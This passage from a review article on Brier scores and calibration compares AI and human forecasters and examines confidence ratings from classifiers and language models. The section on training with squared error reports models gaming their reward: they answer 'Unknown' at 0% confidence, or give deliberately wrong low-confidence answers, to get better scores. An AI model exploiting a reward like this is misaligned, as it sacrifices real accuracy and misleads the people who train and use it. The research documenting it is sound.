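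Because the index takes a square root, it is not strictly proper, although Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that it was. A reader pointed out that for a single question the index is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, acknowledged the error and said that it does not affect the ranking. The order stays the same because the organisers average the scores before taking the root.

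### AI systems and expert forecasters

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison, since a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs answer the same questions. Metaculus picks the AI programs by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared ones can't get a program selected. It uses the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. On a yes/no question, the AI team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for that outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages for each season.

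| Season | AI team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the AI team did, for example 61% instead of 50%. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%, which is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). As a team, the best AI programs now forecast about as well as the professionals.

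In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI program, down from nine in the spring. The professionals did better than the AI team on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the AI team's wins were larger, which the spring average does not show.

Open competitions show a similar change. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI programs held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. A year earlier he had written that the best models could not compete with the best people. He works with a company that makes one of the competing programs.

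On ForecastBench, AI systems passed the general public before they approached the accuracy of superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one between them would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

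This is weaker evidence than the Metaculus result. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and the newest systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though they normally work in teams and revise often. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

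ForecastBench shows AI systems the market prices, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus calculated that submitting the price unchanged would earn a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 when shown the price and only 51.5 without it, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Of 527 sets of forecasts from people and AI systems, 442 were reliably worse than the price, and after a correction for running so many tests, none was reliably better.

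The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market, by 0.0173 and 0.0220 respectively. On the same questions, the superforecasters' unadjusted score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, a skill score of 0.17 with the market as the reference. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, it did slightly worse than the market price. Combining its forecasts with the price did better than the price alone, so its forecasts contained some information that the price did not.

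Some published comparisons are less reliable. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* reports that experts easily beat OpenAI's o3 model, based on a median Brier score of 0.0225 for the experts and a score of 0.1352 for o3. But the experts' mean score over the same 157 questions was 0.1573, which is worse than o3's score.

A forecaster's median Brier score doesn't depend on the size of their worst errors. Someone who says 85% on every question and is right 85% of the time has a median of 0.0225 and a mean of 0.1275. They could lower their median to 0 by saying 100% every time, but their mean would rise to 0.15.

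*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* compares Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score of 0.227 on questions from the betting site Kalshi with superforecasters' scores of 0.15 to 0.20 on different questions. Superforecasters scored about half that, 0.083, on ForecastBench's market questions, so the choice of questions alone could explain a gap of this size.

### Calibration of AI forecasts

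The Metaculus and ForecastBench rankings use total accuracy, so they don't show whether AI systems match experts on calibration. Researchers also disagree about the direction of the models' errors. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge towards 50%, and might give a probability of 60% when the true chance is 85%. This gap adds 0.0625 to the expected Brier score, by the identity for a single answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* found instead that leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions.

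Alur and colleagues correct the hedging with Platt scaling, which adjusts the odds of each forecast. A simple version squares the odds, so a forecast of 60% (odds of 3 to 2) becomes 69% (9 to 4), and one of 90% becomes almost 99%. Forecasts that differed before the correction still differ after it, so any improvement in the Brier score comes from calibration. The same correction would make an overconfident model's calibration worse.

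*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that judging forecasters by calibration can penalize useful forecasting, as it would for System 1 in the ACE data. In results for Claude Opus, calibration and resolution moved in opposite directions. Li and colleagues split their questions into those that resolved by the end of 2024, whose outcomes the model could have seen in training, and those that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward.

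| Questions | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved by the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.11 |
| Resolved from the end of June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.10 |

The model had a better Brier score and a better calibration term on the newer questions, though the plausible ranges for the two calibration terms overlap. But the uncertainty term fell by 0.018, more than the 0.014 fall in the score. Relative to always stating the overall frequency, the model did slightly worse on the newer questions than on the older ones, because it was less able to tell which events would happen.

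## Tests of classifiers and language models

People who test AI systems often judge confidence by calibration error alone. This is a mistake, because a system can lower its calibration error by discarding information, which makes its Brier score worse. The opposite mistake is to read a Brier score as a measure of calibration alone.

### Better calibration from a worse classifier

In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) studied image classifiers, which give each picture a probability for every possible label. One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cat, dog and ship. The raw probabilities are often somewhat miscalibrated, so engineers adjust them afterwards.

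Histogram binning is one way to correct a classifier's probabilities. For the label "cat", it sorts pictures into bins by the probability the classifier gave that label, then replaces every probability in a bin with the share of that bin's pictures that are cats. It repeats this for each of the other nine labels. The new probabilities for a picture may not add up to 100%, so engineers usually rescale them.

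The figures below are averages over seven classifiers, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.781 | 0.063 | 8.282 | 95.1% |
| Histogram binning, not rescaled | 1.832 | 0.009 | 7.177 | 89.0% |
| Histogram binning, rescaled | 1.237 | 0.070 | 7.833 | 89.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression, rescaled | 0.764 | 0.047 | 8.283 | 95.0% |

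The uncertainty term is 9 in every row because each label applies to a tenth of the pictures, and 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9. Binning without rescaling improved the calibration term by 0.054 but reduced resolution by 1.105, about twenty times as much.

Binning loses resolution because it gives every picture in a bin the same probability. Suppose a classifier rates fifty pictures in a bin 90% likely to be cats and the other fifty 30% likely, and both ratings are exactly right, so 45 of the first group and 15 of the second are cats. Binning gives all hundred pictures a probability of 60%. The calibration term is still zero, but the classifier no longer separates the likely cats from the unlikely ones, and its average squared error rises by 0.09.

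Accuracy falls because binning adjusts each label's probability separately. A classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability. If it gives a picture 55% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", but binning replaces those numbers with their bins' averages of 45% and 50%, the answer changes from cat to dog. Rescaling divides all ten probabilities by the same number, which can't change their order, so accuracy stays at 89.0%.

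Binning without rescaling did more damage on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred labels. It cut the calibration term from 0.039 to 0.003, but the Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865 and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Assigning 1% to every label for every picture would have given a Brier score of 0.99.

Resin re-examined a 2022 experiment in which Chirag Gupta and Aaditya Ramdas compared recalibration methods by calibration error. Gupta and Ramdas found that leaving out the rescaling step greatly reduced the error, and called this one of their most striking findings. Resin's calibration terms also improved without rescaling, but the Brier score and accuracy got worse.

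Even the improvement in calibration depends on which check is used. Resin's main analysis checks one label at a time, for example whether 30% of the pictures rated 30% "cat" are cats. A stricter check tests whether a picture's whole list of probabilities is right. On that check, the binned probabilities that hadn't been rescaled had a large calibration term, since a list that doesn't add up to 100% can't be right.

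Isotonic regression, which lets the data choose the bins, did much better. Resin smoothed its results by drawing straight lines between the middles of the bins, so different ratings mostly stayed different. The smoothed version improved calibration less than binning did, but it kept all the resolution and had the best Brier score.

### Asking a language model how sure it is

An image classifier outputs probabilities, but a language model outputs text. Researchers can get a confidence rating from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. They can also train a small program to predict from the model's internal state whether the answer is correct. The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, which works even when a company doesn't give outsiders access to the model's internals.

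The confidence a language model states depends on how the prompt asks for it. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) tested 17 prompts on 11 models and 10 sets of questions. Some prompts asked for a "confidence score" and others for the probability that the answer was correct. The scale was 0 to 100, 0 to 1, E to A, or "very low" to "very high". Some prompts added an explanation of what to consider, examples of rated answers, or a request for the four best guesses.

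Two earlier research teams disagreed about whether stated confidence is well calibrated. Yang and colleagues ran both teams' prompts on the same models and found that one team's prompts gave better calibration, so the wording could explain the disagreement. Small models did best with a plain request for a probability, and longer prompts made them worse. For large models, a prompt that combined a request for a probability, an explanation and five examples lowered the expected calibration error to about 0.07.

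Prompts can also distort the ratings. The smallest model often copied the confidence levels from the examples, and Yang and colleagues removed those answers. Rating confidence in words limits how well a model can score, since the researchers counted "very high" as 90%. A model that was right 98% of the time and always chose "very high" would look 8 points underconfident.

Among the 2024 models in that study, larger models had lower calibration error mainly because they got more answers right, and much less because they became more cautious. This matters for any comparison of models, because a model that always gives 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.30 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.10 if it is right 80% of the time.

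ffrench-Constant and colleagues explained the scale to models in their 2026 test. The prompt asks for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The stronger models tended to say 25% on these questions but were right more often than that. Perhaps they were following the prompt's definition of a guess without noticing that some options were more plausible than others. The researchers acknowledge that stated probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows instructions.

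### The same calibration error, different resolution

Several studies in 2026 reported expected calibration error alongside the components of the Brier score. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) asked which answers a company could act on without human review. They compared eight ways of rating 10,705 answers from one small language model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The model got 81% of them right.

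The table shows five of the methods. The last column gives the share of answers a company could accept if it wanted 95% of the accepted answers to be right.

| Source of confidence | Expected calibration error | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
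| Probabilities of the answer's words | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Separate model built for yes/no decisions | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Same model, asked again to judge the answer | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0% |

The model's stated confidence tied for the lowest calibration error, but no cut-off could pick out a group of answers that was 95% right. The confidence took only eight different values, most of them near the model's overall accuracy, and its ROC area was 0.57, close to the 0.50 expected from chance.

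The classifier had the worst calibration error of these five methods but was by far the most useful. It was underconfident, partly because the researchers had given right answers less weight when training it. Its calibration term and resolution almost cancelled, so its Brier score of 0.16 was the same as for giving 81% confidence every time. The original Brier scores were therefore misleading too, and favoured the yes/no model, which could automate almost nothing.

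Alves and Vermeersch then recalibrated every method with Platt scaling, which keeps the ratings in the same order. Every calibration error fell to 0.02 or less. Because the methods were now about equally calibrated, their Brier scores differed mainly because of their resolution, and the classifier had the best Brier score.

All these results come from one small model answering mostly reading-comprehension questions. A larger model might judge its own answers much better. The classifier also had the advantage of training on about 75,000 graded answers. On six other sets of questions, the share of answers it could accept at the 95% target fell to 20.7%, though no other method could accept more than 0.4%.

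*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers had predicted that three sources of confidence would differ in calibration, but their expected calibration errors were too close to tell apart, at 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for an internal signal and 0.043 for consensus in the model's behaviour. However, consensus had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The pooled figures cover different questions for each signal, which may explain some of the difference.

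In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a small classifier trained on a model's internal state did better than the model's stated confidence on both calibration and resolution. The classifier's calibration term was near zero, while the stated confidence was overconfident and had low resolution. With ratings grouped into ten bins, the Brier score computed from Murphy's three terms differed from the true score by 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence, because ratings within a bin varied widely, and by at most 0.001 for the classifier.

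Confidence may not be the best thing to ask a model to rate. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models also rated other things, including the effort a task involved and their own ability. Effort ratings had the lowest expected calibration error for every model and covered much more of the scale than confidence ratings did.

A difference in Brier score between two calibrated systems usually comes from resolution. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They trained one version on complete examples and the other on examples with the passages that didn't contain an answer removed, and calibrated both on the same data. For the language model Qwen, the first version had a Brier score of 0.088 and the second 0.106. The first version's resolution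 was better by 0.015 and its calibration term by only 0.002, so its lower score came mostly from better resolution rather than better calibration.

### A more accurate model with worse calibration

When models answer questions themselves, the uncertainty term in their Brier scores depends on their accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models the same 200 questions three times, and one person answered them once with internet access and a minute per question. The last column below, calculated from their accuracy figures, is the uncertainty term minus the Brier score. This equals resolution minus the calibration term, so higher is better.

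| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Resolution minus calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.024 |

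Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a lower Brier score, but its calibration error was higher by 0.031. That calibration gap is several times the variation between runs, which was 0.002 for Opus and 0.007 for Sonnet. About half of the difference in Brier score comes from the uncertainty term, which was 0.190 for Opus and 0.207 for Sonnet. The rest must come mainly from Opus's better resolution.

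Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Standard show the same pattern. Gemini's Brier score was 0.014 lower and its calibration error 0.019 higher, but the evidence is weaker because its calibration error varied by that much from run to run. Gemini's uncertainty term was 0.036 lower (0.143 against 0.179), which is more than its lead in the Brier score. That lead therefore comes entirely from getting more answers right, and Gemini's confidence ratings improved its score less than GPT-5's did.

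Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini had the same Brier score to three decimal places. Smoothed calibration error, which doesn't need bins, was 0.059 for Opus and 0.115 for Gemini. The paper describes Opus as the best-calibrated model because its unrounded Brier score was slightly lower. The calibration errors support the claim that Opus was better calibrated than Gemini, but the Brier scores don't.

The paper also concludes that larger models are better calibrated, because the larger model in each generation always had the lower Brier score. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are an exception when calibration is measured directly. The human tester had the lowest calibration error and the highest value in the last column, but answered far fewer questions correctly than Gemini. One person's single attempt can't show how people in general would compare.

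### Measures from psychology

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 with the methods psychologists use to study people's insight. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. After each judgment, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each task used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences.

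A Brier score can't be computed from these ratings, but the type 2 ROC area and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ can. The ratio estimates how much of the evidence behind an answer is reflected in the confidence rating. It ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models' ratings were useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, though less so than those of an ideal observer with the same ability.

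The ROC area and the ratio sometimes disagreed. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the ROC area differed between tasks while the ratio did not. The ROC area closely followed how good each model was at the task, with a rank correlation of 0.9 across models and tasks. DeepSeek's ratings on positive and negative sentences had a larger ROC area than Mistral's on speech and writing, but Mistral had the higher ratio. DeepSeek was better at its task than Mistral was at its own, which raised DeepSeek's ROC area. A researcher who used only the ROC area would conclude that DeepSeek had more insight.

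Bias can also mean a preference for one answer over the other. Servajean and Servajean told the models that wrongly giving a particular answer would be especially risky, and measured how far this moved the dividing point between the two answers. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks, and the other models usually did too. This bias is separate from overconfidence, since a model can avoid risky answers and still be too sure of the answers it does give.

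ffrench-Constant and colleagues reported signed bias as well. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst Brier score at 0.367, was severely overconfident on questions about physical situations and about the exact wording of books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. A single bias figure over all the questions would partly hide this difference.

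### Training on squared error

Training a language model only to give right answers can make its confidence ratings less accurate. The usual method, reinforcement learning, rewards each right answer, so the model loses no reward by claiming certainty. Damani and colleagues subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence from this reward. As shown earlier, the combined reward favours both the most likely answer and an honest rating.

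A Qwen model with seven billion parameters was trained on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. Some of the necessary passages were removed, which gave the model good reason to be unsure. The results below are for the original question set.

| Training | Accuracy | ROC area | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
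| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Reward for right answers minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

After training that rewarded only correct answers, the model's Brier score equalled its error rate, 37%, as expected from a model that reports 100% confidence almost every time. Its calibration term was about 0.37², or 0.137. The second reward removed nearly all of this term and lowered the total score by 0.16, so most of the improvement came from calibration and the rest from better resolution. Accuracy hardly changed, and there is no sign that the model gave wrong answers on purpose.

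The second model had also written out its doubts before giving a rating, so Damani and colleagues tested whether this step, rather than the reward, explained its lower calibration error. Asking the first model to write out its doubts reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The second model's error was 0.09 even without this step, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt.

The gains carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the model trained on squared error had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the one trained on right answers only. The model trained on squared error still sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

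Accuracy should be reported alongside the Brier score, because a model can have a better Brier score than another and still get more questions wrong. This happened in the maths experiments by Damani and colleagues, who trained one version of the model on 500 examples of written doubts before the main training. When tested on subjects other than maths, this version had a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for the version without the extra training, and its calibration error was also lower. But its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9%. The researchers suspect that the extra training made it forget some of what it knew.

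Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models learn to give wrong answers with low confidence when the reward favours it. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model under different rewards. The table gives its accuracy on HotpotQA questions after the researchers removed two source passages at random.

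| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model trained on squared error alone stopped answering questions correctly. Near the end of training, it gave responses such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which earn a perfect Brier score. This happened on all four question sets.

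As shown earlier, doubling the weight on squared error makes a deliberately wrong answer score better on average than the best answer when the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. With the doubled weight, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave deliberately wrong answers mainly where it was unsure.

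The same reward had different effects on two sets of maths questions. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On BigMath, accuracy barely changed, even on hard questions that the model got right only about a third of the time. A model may therefore fail to find a loophole in its reward, and Tan and colleagues don't yet know when a model will find one.

On all four sets, equal weighting kept accuracy close to that of training for right answers only. It also gave well-calibrated ratings on BigMath. But a reward that mixed squared and logarithmic penalties cut accuracy on easy DeepMath questions from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it never favours wrong answers.

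*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the reward of Damani and colleagues, but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the squared error to the probability a model gives each possible confidence figure, so the model gets the best result by putting all the probability on the figure closest to its true chance of being right. The paper's proof takes that chance as fixed, so it covers the choice of figure but not the choice of answer.

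### Guess rates

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer a question correctly.

This guess rate depends on whether a model answers, not on how confident it says it is. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, with 95% confidence in each right answer. The first answers 20 of the other 40 questions wrongly, with 10% confidence in each answer, and declines the rest. The second answers only four wrongly, but with 100% confidence, and declines the rest. The second model has a lower guess rate than the first (10% against 50%) but a worse Brier score on the questions it answered (0.065 against 0.004).

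The second model gives four wrong answers instead of twenty, so it is safer for someone who ignores the confidence ratings. Someone who reads the ratings is safer with the first model, because all its wrong answers have low ratings.

The guess rate does not measure how much a model knows, and calibration error can have the same limitation. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a guess rate of 100%. A model that answers 20 correctly, guesses wrongly on 40 and declines 40 has a guess rate of 50%, but it gives four times as many wrong answers. The guess rate should therefore be reported with accuracy.

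### Which measure should lead

Resin argues that researchers should judge calibration as part of a proper score and not by itself. The binning experiment is strong evidence for this, since calibration error improved sevenfold while the number of mistakes doubled. Merging groups of calibrated ratings leaves calibration error at zero but can never improve the Brier score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues add that a proper score rewards honest ratings and, unlike expected calibration error, doesn't depend on a choice of bins. Zhang and colleagues used the Brier score for their main comparisons and its parts to explain the differences.

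Yang and colleagues treat calibration as their main measure and report other properties separately. They note that a lower Brier score can come from higher resolution rather than better calibration. Calibration error is also easier to interpret, since an error of 0.07 means that the ratings are typically 7 points away from the hit rates, while a Brier score of 0.15 has no such plain meaning. Servajean and Servajean note that a user who sees a single rating will misread it if the model is badly calibrated, however well the model separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

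Yang and colleagues also report the variance of a model's ratings to capture what calibration error misses. This variance equals resolution if calibration is perfect, but can be a very poor estimate of it otherwise. For example, a model that gives ratings of 10% or 90% at random has high variance but no resolution.

The disagreement is partly due to differences between the tests. Resin's classifiers give a probability to every label, so they all have the same uncertainty term and none can lower its score by giving a wrong answer with near-zero confidence. Most tests of language models score the model's confidence in its own answer, so the uncertainty term can differ between models and a model can lower its score in this way. Resin's argument is much stronger for tests that score a probability for every label.

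Researchers could ask a language model for a probability for every option on a multiple-choice test and score it with Brier's original sum. A model that knew more would still get a lower (better) score, so the score still wouldn't measure calibration alone. But a model could no longer get a perfect score just by picking an option it knows is wrong and giving it a probability of zero. Open-ended questions have no fixed list of options, so the model's rating of its own answer is often the only probability available.
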